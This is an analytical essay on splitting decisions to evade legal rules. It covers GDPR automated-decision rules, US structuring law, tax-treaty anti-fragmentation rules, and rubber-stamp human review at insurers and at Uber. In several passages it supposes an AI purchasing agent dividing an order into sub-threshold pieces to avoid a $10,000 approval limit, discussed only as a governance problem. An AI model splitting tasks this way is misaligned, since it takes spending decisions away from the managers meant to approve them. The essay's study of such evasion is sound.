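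Dutch litigation over the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola is a better test, because a driver's income depends on thousands of small automated choices about who gets which ride. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court declined to apply Article 22 to ride allocation, whose effects it considered short-term, or to temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which it considered reversible. These results count against the cumulative doctrine.

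The same court did apply Article 22 to Ola's automatic fines for poor performance. Mike takes this as recognition that modest fines have a profound cumulative effect, but the reasoning he reports fits each fine on its own, because each was a penalty that changed the driver's contractual rights. He also suggests that drivers could win on ride allocation with long-term evidence of lost income. They might, but he infers this from the order in which the court dealt with the issues, and he cites no case decided that way. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), whose collection of cases he draws on, says significance should be assessed case by case, which is consistent with his argument but doesn't confirm it.

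His best support comes from Italy's data protection authority. It found that Article 22 covered Deliveroo's automated ranking of riders because the ranking controlled who could work the busiest hours, although no single shift was decisive. But the ranking lasted from one shift to the next, so the authority could have treated it as a single significant judgment about each rider.

Several of Mike's other cases concern different questions. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed, but the dispute was about whether staff in Kraków had really reviewed the closures. Italy's Supreme Court accepted that continuous scoring of car-sharing customers was profiling, but profiling alone does not bring it under Article 22. The Buona Scuola case, about an algorithm that assigned teachers to Italian schools, was decided under administrative law.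 Austria's data protection authority found it unlawful for the employment service to sort jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work, but a federal court overturned that finding.

Courts can also avoid the issue. In a Dutch case about SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, the claimants argued that submitting a risk report about someone was already an Article 22 decision. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court accepted that a report had a significant effect but gave no opinion on whether the report met the article's definition. The court instead considered the effect under the right to private life.

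Mike's test for significance also reduces the need for his doctrine. He distinguishes "transactional non-selection", such as failing to receive one ride, from "positional assessment", in which an algorithm flags, penalizes or downgrades a person in a way that affects later opportunities. A missed ride that doesn't affect the driver's standing isn't significant under this test, and it is unclear why a hundred of them should be. If the algorithm downgrades the driver, that may be significant by itself. Adding steps together therefore matters mainly in cases between these two, where each step changes a person's position slightly, as with the £40 increases. His argument from purpose is persuasive there, because a lender could otherwise easily defeat Article 22, but he has no decided case on such facts.

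A court that accepted the doctrine would also have to decide when the small steps became a decision. For the lender, that could be after one year of increases or after four. Mike wants regulators to publish criteria for this, and he mentions that a company assessing a system's risks could adopt impact thresholds that trigger human intervention. The lender could require an officer's review whenever the software has raised a limit by more than £500 since the last human decision. With increases of £40 a month, the review would happen in the thirteenth month.

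### Telling a split from a division of labor

Organizations divide decisions into steps, usually for good reasons. Long before they used AI, companies had different people order goods, approve invoices and make payments, partly because this makes fraud harder. An employer that spends five minutes on each of 1,000 applications needs about 83 hours, so it will probably need a filter. If the law treated all connected steps as one decision, a spell-checker used on a loan refusal letter would be part of the lending decision. Tax law has the same difficulty with its step transaction doctrine, which can treat formally separate steps as one.

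The best way to detect artificial splitting is usually to compare what the organization did with what it would have done without the rule. If the equipment buyer used to place one large order a year and switched to twelve small ones the week after the $10,000 limit began, the limit probably explains the change. Artificial splitting is more likely if the company pays twelve delivery charges or gives up a bulk discount, and less likely if it has always bought supplies monthly or if the laboratory needed the equipment at different times.

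An unusual number of orders just below the threshold can also be a sign of splitting, but it may have an innocent explanation. A department might cut an $11,000 order to $9,500 because it would rather buy less than wait for approval. If it orders the other $1,500 of equipment the next morning, however, it has split the purchase. To tell the difference, an investigator needs the totals by supplier and purpose as well as the size of each order.

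When a decision is split by function or actor, an investigator can learn more from how the parts relate to each other. A "pre-scoring module" that works only with the same vendor's "final scoring module" probably has no independent use, unlike a document scanner that the company also uses for contracts and invoices. It also matters whether the last person in the process can see and restore what the earlier stages removed, since an employer with nothing to hide has little reason to keep the 990 rejected files from the manager. With AI agents, the written instructions may show whether the split was meant to avoid the rule. An instruction to divide larger purchases until each part falls below the $10,000 limit proves avoidance, but an instruction to keep every order under $10,000 doesn't, because the company may simply want small purchases.

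None of this evidence would help most of the rejected applicants. The employer may have installed its filter simply because nobody had 83 hours to spare, and the manager may be able to open any file. If the rule protects only the choice of the person hired, the employer has complied. To protect the other applicants, the drafter has to define each rejection as a separate decision, which would cover the filter whatever the employer's motive. A person would then have to take part in 990 more decisions, and at five minutes each the employer would lose nearly all the time the filter saved.

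## How cash-reporting and business-tax law deal with splitting

US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers split deposits and withdrawals to avoid these reports, much as an AI agent could split an order for laboratory equipment to avoid a limit. US law came to address this in two ways. An aggregation rule requires banks to add a customer's transactions together, whatever the customer intended. Customers who split transactions in order to avoid the report also commit a crime called structuring.

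### How splitting became a crime

Congress created the reporting duty in the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 to help investigators find money laundering and other crimes. The threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, the Treasury Secretary told Congress that month that his department was working on increases that would depend on how long a bank has known a customer.

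An early case closely resembles the twelve equipment orders. In November 1980, a man named Anzalone bought three checks totaling just over $25,000 from a Boston bank in one day. Over the next three weeks, he bought nine more for $75,000. No check exceeded $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. Prosecutors charged Anzalone but not the bank. At his trial, the prosecutor asked what would be left of the reporting law if anyone could turn one sum of cash into twelve transactions.

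In *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed Anzalone's conviction. The Act allowed the Treasury to require reports from customers as well as banks, but the Treasury's regulation required them only from banks. Neither the Act nor the regulation stated that customers couldn't divide a large transaction, a gap that a 1981 report to Congress had pointed out. The court held that the government could close the loophole in plain language, but couldn't jail someone who had no fair warning. A brief by the U.S. Department of Justice lists appeals courts on both sides of the question.

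One judge in *Anzalone* agreed with the result but distinguished same-day purchases from purchases on different days. On the first day, Anzalone had used two branches, and two tellers at one of them. The judge thought the bank already had a duty to report that day's total, so a jury could find that Anzalone had tried to hide it. But someone who buys one $8,500 check on Monday and another on Tuesday never creates a duty to report, and the judge saw nothing obviously wrong with that.

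In 1986, Congress made both kinds of splitting a crime if the customer acted "for the purpose of evading" the report. According to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

Courts soon had to decide how much a customer had to know to be guilty of the offense. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned a gambler who owed a Nevada casino $160,000. He arrived with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report it. The casino then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks, where he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. He admitted that he wanted to avoid the banks' reports, but said he hadn't known it was illegal to split the transactions.

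The Court ruled for him by five votes to four. The penalty applied only to people who "willfully" broke the law, and the majority read this as requiring proof that he knew splitting was illegal. It argued that people can split transactions without a bad motive. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week because she thinks a report would make a tax audit more likely, and another depositor might fear that reports would attract burglars. The majority also quoted an 1873 decision about a two-cent stamp tax on checks of $20 or more, in which the Court said a man could lawfully pay a $20 debt with two $10 checks. The dissenters replied that anyone who splits tens of thousands of dollars to avoid a report already knows that the law regulates such transactions.

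*Structuring*, an archived section of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, reports that prosecutors had to drop many pending cases as a result, because investigators generally hadn't collected evidence of what defendants knew about the structuring law. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offense in September 1994. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove that the customer meant to avoid the report, but not that the customer knew structuring was a crime.

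### What the aggregation rule does without proof of intent

*Aggregation*, the current federal regulation in the eCFR, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in or out on one business day. All of the bank's domestic branches count together, and a weekend deposit counts as Monday's. If a restaurant owner deposits $6,000 in cash and then another $5,000 on the same business day, the bank must therefore file a report, without having to decide whether she was trying to avoid one.

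The aggregation rule is easy to apply, but a customer can get around it by waiting a day. If she deposits $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday, the bank doesn't add the deposits together. Spreading deposits over any number of days is an offense, but only if she intended to avoid a report.

The aggregation rule also depends on what the bank knows. A similar rule for casinos, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, goes further by treating a casino as having the necessary knowledge if an employee has it, including from examining the casino's books and logs. This matters for AI limits because a company can easily avoid knowing its own totals, for example by giving each purchasing agent a separate account. A company subject to a legal limit on delegating to AI might both split the decisions and count them, whereas under the cash rules the customer splits the transactions and the bank counts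 them.

### What the offense cost honest depositors

Intent is hard to observe, so investigators relied mainly on patterns of deposits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could seize a bank account by showing probable cause that the owner had structured transactions, without charging anyone with a crime. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed these seizures in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017).

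The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) drew a random sample of 306 from the 431 investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had used civil forfeiture mainly because of structuring. It excluded cases that didn't qualify or in which it couldn't determine the source of the money, which left 278. In 252 of those, or 91%, TIGTA found no evidence that the money came from crime or was involved in any crime apart from structuring. The IRS had established tax violations in only 21 of the 252, and the government kept $17.1 million in the other 231.

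The 91% comes from a sample of seizures only, so it doesn't show that most people who split deposits are innocent. Some of the owners may well have wanted to avoid a report, which is a crime even if the money was earned legally. TIGTA thought the pattern in many cases was compelling and might indicate tax avoidance. The stronger criticism is about procedure. Agents usually interviewed owners only after taking the money. In 54 investigations the owners gave realistic explanations or defenses, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the IRS had considered them. Only one of the 252 cases reached a judgment in court. Law enforcement agencies also had a financial interest in seizures. By September 2015, they had received $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2015.

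The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in unusual cases. Structuring such money is still an offense, but the Taxpayer First Act of 2019 put limits on seizures into law. According to *Congress Reins in IRS Abuse of Federal Forfeiture Laws*, by the advocacy group FreedomWorks, the Act requires the government to show probable cause that the money is connected to illegal activity, and lets owners challenge a seizure immediately. *Beyond Taxes*, by the Institute for Justice, which represented some of the owners, reports that structuring's share of IRS seizures fell from over 25% in 2012 to 0.5% in 2019. Most of the change probably came from the 2014 policy, since the law took effect only in July 2019.

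### Four ways to add up the twelve orders

The company with the twelve equipment orders could use either tool. For an aggregation rule, it must choose which orders to add together.

| Orders added together | What the rule catches | How the agent could still avoid it | An innocent buyer it also catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders on one day | Twelve orders on the same day | Place one order a day | Someone who buys a $6,000 freezer and $5,000 of unrelated chemicals in one afternoon |
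| All orders in one month | Twelve orders in the same month | Place one order a month for a year | A busy department that spends $10,000 on routine supplies by the third week |
| All orders from one supplier in twelve months | Twelve orders from the same supplier, even a month apart | Use twelve suppliers | A laboratory that spends $900 a month on gloves and passes the limit in the twelfth month |
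| All orders for one purpose | All twelve, whatever their dates or suppliers | Record each order under a different purpose | A researcher who buys a $7,000 microscope and later finds that it needs a $4,000 camera |

The daily total copies the rule for banks and would do little here, because an agent that places one order a day would finish in just over two working weeks without anyone's approval. A broader rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires businesses that receive cash to add up a customer's payments over twelve months if the payments belong to one transaction or to "related transactions". A company that added up orders by purpose over a year would catch all twelve, unless the agent could choose the purpose it recorded. Even then, if the agent invents a different project for each related order, an investigator can prove that the records are false without knowing why the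 orders were small.

Aggregation works less well for approvals than for reports. A bank that reports after the second deposit can include the first, so the government still learns the full amount. But a manager who first hears about the equipment when the second order brings the total to $18,000 can't refuse the first $9,000, and she may feel obliged to approve the rest because half a laboratory is useless. The company could fix this by making the agent submit the expected cost of the whole project before its first order, though that estimate can't include a camera that nobody yet knows is needed.

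The company could also copy the offense by forbidding anyone to divide a purchase to avoid approval. This would cover a manager who tells the agent to spread orders over twelve months and twelve suppliers, a tactic that only the purpose rule in the table would catch. But it wouldn't cover an agent that drifted into small orders without anyone intending the split. It might also lead to unfair accusations against a laboratory that orders $9,000 of equipment at a time because its storeroom holds no more. An auditor couldn't tell that laboratory from a dishonest one by the order history alone.

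It therefore makes sense to add orders together broadly but to punish people only after hearing their explanation. Adding orders together delays the researcher with the microscope by a few minutes, or at worst by the two days an approval takes, whereas an employee falsely accused of deliberate splitting could lose her job. The broad rule also becomes more burdensome if nobody updates the threshold. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1970 (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*), so inflation has brought transactions of ever smaller real value under the rule.

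### Decisions that can't be added up

All four rules in the table work by adding amounts together, so two orders of $9,000 count as $18,000. Some AI decisions can also be added up, such as the lender's £40 increases in a credit limit, but most decisions split by function can't. If one tool checks an applicant's identity, another estimates her income and a third decides how soon an officer sees her file, there is no total that would show whether the software has decided her application.

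If a regulator assigned points to decisions, such as three for a score and one for a change in queue order, and required human review above five points, the numbers would be arbitrary and vendors would redesign their tools to earn fewer points. Decisions also affect each other in a way that payments don't. The second $9,000 order costs the same whatever happened to the first, but if an identity check wrongly rejects an applicant, it no longer matters how fairly the other tools would have treated her.

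A regulator could instead count people, for example by requiring human review once a hiring filter has rejected 100 applicants. This would limit how many people software can reject on its own, but it would treat the hundredth applicant differently from the ninety-ninth for no reason related to either of them.

### The tax treaty rule for preparatory activities

International tax law has a rule against splitting that doesn't depend on adding up amounts. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as a branch or a factory. The OECD Model Tax Convention, a template for these treaties, exempts places where a company does only "preparatory or auxiliary" work, such as storing goods or collecting information. A company could use this exemption by dividing one business among several places and claiming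 that each did only such work.

Article 5(4.1), which the OECD added to the model in 2017, is meant to prevent this. It applies to activities that one company, or closely related companies, carry on in the same country. If the activities are complementary parts of a cohesive business operation, and together amount to more than preparatory or auxiliary work, none of the places where they are carried on can use the exemption. The exemption also fails if one of the places is already a permanent establishment and the others complement it. For example, a foreign furniture company might store sofas in a warehouse while its local subsidiary sells them from a shop nearby. The company can't claim that the warehouse is a separate, minor activity, because the shop needs it to complete its sales. An office that only researches the market for an unrelated product could keep its exemption. The tax authority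 doesn't have to prove that anyone chose the arrangement to avoid tax.

These treaty rules closely resemble the EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks and the European Commission's draft rule on combined systems. Both tax law and AI law exempt minor work and then have to deal with organizations that split major work into minor pieces. The lender's three tools would fail a test modeled on Article 5(4.1), because each contributes to the same loan decision and together they do much more than prepare it. A spam filter on the lender's email would pass. The Commission's draft also has a counterpart to the treaty rule for places that complement an existing permanent establishment. Under the draft, a document scanner can lose its exemption when it feeds a high-risk scoring model.

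The main difference is who has to be connected. Article 5(4.1) joins activities only within one company or a group of closely related companies, so the furniture company could avoid it by paying an independent firm to store and deliver the sofas. If an AI rule joined only tools from related vendors, the lender could avoid it by buying tools from three unrelated vendors. The drafter could prevent this by joining all the tools that one lender uses for one decision, whoever made them. An independent broker that filters applicants before they reach the lender would still be outside the rule.

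This kind of test is also less predictable than a dollar limit. A purchasing manager can calculate whether two orders exceed $10,000, but two competent lawyers could disagree about whether an income estimator and a tool that orders the queue form one cohesive operation. That uncertainty is easier to justify when treating the tools as one operation leads to extra documentation and human review than when it could send someone to prison.

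## Recommendations that people almost always accept

A lender can evade a rule that treats several tools as one system if the rule covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The lender can put a credit officer at the end of the process and describe the whole system as advice. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for using people as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automated process.

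One of Wagner's examples is police searches of air passengers. An algorithm picks out passengers from booking records and social media data, and officers decide whom to search. Border guards in the EU have an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveler. Wagner thinks officers are very unlikely to ignore the algorithm's leads, though he bases this partly on conversations with people who know the subject. Officers, unlike the software's developers, are personally liable for mistakes, and Wagner treats heavy liability as a sign that the person is there to take the blame. His other signs of quasi-automation include reviewers who have too little time, training or information, or who hardly ever disagree with the algorithm.

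The best-known reason people accept nearly every recommendation is automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too readily. But even reviewers who don't trust the system at all may accept its recommendations if their employer makes it slow or risky to disagree.

### How advice comes to settle the outcome

Suppose each of the lender's officers has to clear 240 files in an eight-hour day, which allows two minutes a file. The screen opens with the software's answer already selected, so an officer can agree with one click. To disagree, she has to write down her reasons and get a manager's approval, which takes 15 minutes including reading the file. If she disagrees ten times, that takes 150 minutes, and her time to check each of the other 230 files for mistakes falls from two minutes to about 86 seconds.

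Employers have a good reason to ask only those who disagree for an explanation, since staff might otherwise overrule good scores on a hunch. Green reports that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval when child-welfare staff override its risk tool. The lender could instead ask officers for a sentence of reasons whether or not they agree. That would remove the imbalance, but busy officers would probably paste the same sentence into every file where they agreed.

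Officers also have to think about blame. Suppose the software recommends declining an applicant, but the officer thinks he is 90% likely to repay. If she approves the loan, there is a 10% chance that he will default, with her name on the override. If she declines it, nobody will find out whether he would have repaid. The lender may want her to take that risk, but she gains almost nothing from it. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may accept an output because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves correct. They may also feel unqualified to question a system that works with specialized data.

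Reviewers who accept an AI tool's recommendations for long enough may lose the ability to catch its errors. Spatola reports from his own experiments that people came to rely more over time on AI tools that gave them direct answers. When the tools later gave wrong answers, these people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. His account gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. Green, drawing on older research on automation, adds that judging a prediction's quality is harder than making a prediction oneself. Yet the staff asked to find a tool's mistakes usually predict less well than the tool, which is why their employer bought it.

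The EU AI Act addresses only part of this. It requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the bias also has organizational causes that the provider doesn't control. A provider can put a warning on the officer's screen, but it can't reduce her load of 240 files. The Act also requires the business using the system to assign oversight to competent people, but that may not be enough. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

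### Job candidates with low scores

*Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK regulator ICO, describes employers whose recruitment tools give each candidate a "fit" score. Most of the employers considered this decision support, because hiring managers had to look at the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that in practice these employers were making solely automated decisions. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

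In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but she reads the green ones first, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked on each one. A successful candidate in the same hiring round may have received a careful human decision. The ICO expects employers either to give every candidate a careful human review or to apply the UK's safeguards for automated decisions.

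Unlike the manager who saw only ten finalists from a thousand applicants, this manager could open every file, but the low scorers were hardly better off. Nothing in the case study suggests that anyone meant to deceive. A manager with one vacancy and hundreds of applications has good reason to start with the most likely candidates, and the coloring shows which those are. The ICO doesn't report how often managers skipped low scorers, so its findings show that the practice exists but not how common it is. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

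### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check claims against a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. If a test or treatment wasn't on the list for the patient's diagnosis, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a doctor. According to former employees, the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

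Internal documents showed over 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take her about 40 hours at that pace. A later ProPublica report, republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, found that Cigna's dashboards allowed four minutes for a prior authorization (advance approval of a treatment). Doctors complained that they couldn't do the job well in that time. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about sixty doctors working full time for two months.

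Automation bias explains little of this. It would mean that the doctors compared the software's output with a patient's records and trusted the software too much, but they didn't look at the records. PxDx was also simple software that used a list Cigna had developed more than a decade earlier, so firms don't need machine learning to have reviewers sign off on decisions without examining them.

Cigna's projections help explain why it didn't pay for real review. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to reject over 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or around $135 per rejection. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. On those figures, reviewing each claim properly would have cost Cigna more than paying it, and Cigna had paid all of these claims before adding the test.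 The signature requirement was supposed to ensure that denials were careful, but the system made denials cheap enough for Cigna to save money by rejecting these claims without proper review.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. ProPublica relied on former employees for its account of what the doctors did, but a spreadsheet of case counts supports it, and Cigna declined to answer detailed questions about the numbers.

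### UnitedHealth's staff targets

Reviewers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, had much more information about their patients. The company manages nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US public insurance program for older people. Its nH Predict tool predicts how long a patient will need to stay by comparing her with six million others in a database. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, investigated how staff used these predictions.

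Case managers, some of them trained therapists, collected the medical records, ran the tool and recommended either more care or an end to payment. A company doctor made the final decision. In 2022, naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' total days within 3% of the tool's predictions, and in 2023 it cut the margin to under 1%. If the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101. If one of them then needed six extra days of intravenous antibiotics, the case manager would miss her target unless she got other patients out a total of five days early.

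The company replied that the target used company-wide data, was one of several measures of performance and didn't apply to the care of any individual patient. That may describe the policy accurately, but a target for the total still gives a case manager a reason to refuse an individual patient. Several former employees thought the tool itself was useful but objected to managers treating its prediction as a date to meet.

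The doctors who made the final decision were supposed to correct for this. But when staff complained that one of them kept overturning their recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading" everything they wrote. A senior manager told STAT that the company didn't know of any such complaints and that it trained its doctors to read all the documents. If the staff's account is right, naviHealth had split meaningful review between a case manager who knew the patient but had a target to meet and a doctor who had the authority to decide but may not have read the file.

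UnitedHealth has consistently said that nH Predict is only a guide and that medical directors decide coverage under Medicare's criteria. The internal documents are strong evidence that the target existed, but the evidence that it caused particular denials is weaker because it comes largely from a few former employees. One of them, Amber Lynch, lost her job after missing her targets and her deadlines for paperwork. STAT didn't report how often the medical directors departed from the prediction.

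Two patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They claim that it used nH Predict to deny coverage in violation of its insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Social media posts often cite the case as proof that the tool has a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, explains that this figure covers only denials that patients appealed. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appeals succeeded but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody has tested the other 99,800 denials, and patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal.

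A judge let part of the case continue in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about how the tool works and "whether it was designed to supplant physician decision-making". National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the court refused two of seven requests, including one for documents about staff incentives to use the tool. Becker’s *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports only one refusal. If the court did refuse the incentives request, the families will find it harder to prove that targets determined what the reviewers did.

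The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota then reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the families can sue on behalf of other patients (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The case still hadn't reached trial in August, when the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defense about premiums (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

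### Reviewers who disagree

Some reviewers often overrule their tools. Green cites evidence, including work by Stevenson (2018), that judges in several US jurisdictions frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. He also cites De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), who studied the tool that Allegheny County uses to help decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. Staff overrode many of the tool's errors, even though the county's rules made it harder to disagree with the tool than to agree.

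These findings are several years old and concern statistical risk scores. A language model can add a fluent explanation to its recommendation, which may make the recommendation harder to reject. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Spatola, drawing on an analysis by Stanford's AI institute, says explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, such as when checking the explanation takes less effort than doing the task without help.

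The judges and the child-welfare staff still had advantages over Cigna's doctors, because they had the case in front of them as well as a score, and the decision was part of their job before the tool was introduced. Judges also have no manager who grades them on how closely they follow a prediction. The naviHealth case managers knew their patients too, but their employer measured them against the tool. Knowing the case therefore doesn't help much if reviewers are penalized for using that knowledge.

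Blame may also work differently for judges. The public may hold a judge responsible if she releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but if she detains him, nobody can show that he would have behaved well. She is therefore safest when she rejects the software's advice to release someone. The lender's officer faces a similar imbalance, but her safest choice is to agree with the software. This is an inference from the incentives, but it fits the evidence that judges mostly departed from the scores to detain people.

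Green reports that these overrides increased detention, and that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The judges met the usual conditions for real human control, but the results were arguably worse than if they had followed the tool. Frequent disagreement shows that the software hasn't settled the outcome, but the reviewer may not have improved it.

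People without targets or quotas to meet can also judge AI recommendations poorly. Green cites a study of London police testing live facial recognition. The officers had no duty to follow the system, but they judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested ratings. They were looking at the evidence itself and had no insurer pressing them to agree, but their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and even experienced radiologists were susceptible.

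### Whether human oversight excuses a bad tool

Green's larger objection is that requiring human oversight can make people accept tools they would otherwise reject. Courts and agencies worry that an algorithm makes errors, then approve it because a person can correct them. If people can't reliably correct the errors, the requirement removes the pressure to fix or abandon the tool.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was concerned about errors and bias, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because judges have no reason to look at the score if it can't change any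 sentence, and somebody has to make sure it is good enough if it can.

Agencies that have advertised a tool as better than humans can also defend it by pointing to the human involved. Austria's employment service praised its system for classifying jobseekers as objective and precise, but called it a "second opinion" when critics complained. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but he blamed sloppy work by the detectives, who could have investigated properly but hadn't chosen the software.

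One could reply that removing the human would be worse. People can easily spot some errors, as the child-welfare staff did, and software may fail to detect cases it can't handle. EDPS describes a welfare applicant whose income records conflict with what she declared. An official could telephone her, but a system with no way to refer the case would decide it anyway. Green agrees that governments shouldn't simply abandon oversight and leave these decisions to algorithms.

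A regulator could instead allow full automation and let people appeal to a human afterwards, much as UK law now does for most significant decisions. This is more honest than falsely claiming that a human reviewed the decision, but it helps only those who appeal. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, and that patients or their doctors appealed only about 12% of the refusals, although over 80% of those appeals succeeded. These figures don't show how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong, but they suggest that a right of appeal would leave many mistakes uncorrected.

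EDPS proposes keeping the reviewer but presuming the process is automated wherever staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations. An organization would then have to design its oversight as if the system operated alone, and it couldn't treat a reviewer's signature as a safeguard. Green would go further for public bodies. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the tool suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could use the tool only after public review and approval.

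This would delay some useful tools, and it would be hard to extend to private firms, since voters don't approve an insurer's software purchases. Its main advantage is that the agency has to defend the tool before any reviewer is named on a case file. The agency would also need evidence about its own reviewers, for example from cases where it already knows the tool is wrong.

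## Testing whether the human reviewer decided anything

The EU's data protection authorities had to work out when a human reviewer takes a decision out of Article 22. The European Data Protection Board, where those authorities agree on common interpretations, warns in its guidelines that an organization "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes this warning in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) and adds that the guidelines require a reviewer to consider all the relevant data. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (Veale, Binns and Van Kleek, 2018) reports that the reviewer also needs "authority and competence" and may not "routinely apply" the software's output.

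### The Uber and Ola rulings

Two Dutch courts applied this standard to the same company and reached opposite results. Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud, and Uber closed their accounts. Uber told the Amsterdam District Court in 2021 that a specialized team investigated each flag, using internal protocols and its own experience, and that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

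The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023. Uber again said that staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. But the court held that Uber hadn't shown their work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case. Nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court also had no example or figure for drivers the team had contacted between a temporary block and the decision whether to close the account for good. WageIndicator's last paragraph gives the opposite result, apparently by mistake. Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) both report that the court rejected Uber's argument about human review.

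The first court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that staff had followed it. If each employee clicks after ten seconds, requiring two to agree adds only ten seconds of review. The appeal ruling doesn't establish that the Kraków staff did nothing, or that a reviewer must always talk to the person affected.

The court ruled against Ola on the same day. According to WageIndicator, drivers had asked Ola about its "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how it allocated rides. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about both companies' algorithms. The companies therefore had to disclose more about their decisions, so the drivers had a way to check them.

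A later case concerned whether any human had reviewed the decisions at all. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million for deactivating accounts automatically between 2018 and 2022. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the authority found no human assessment before drivers lost their income. Uber is appealing. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, the company says it has never automated a permanent deactivation.

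### Five questions about a reviewer

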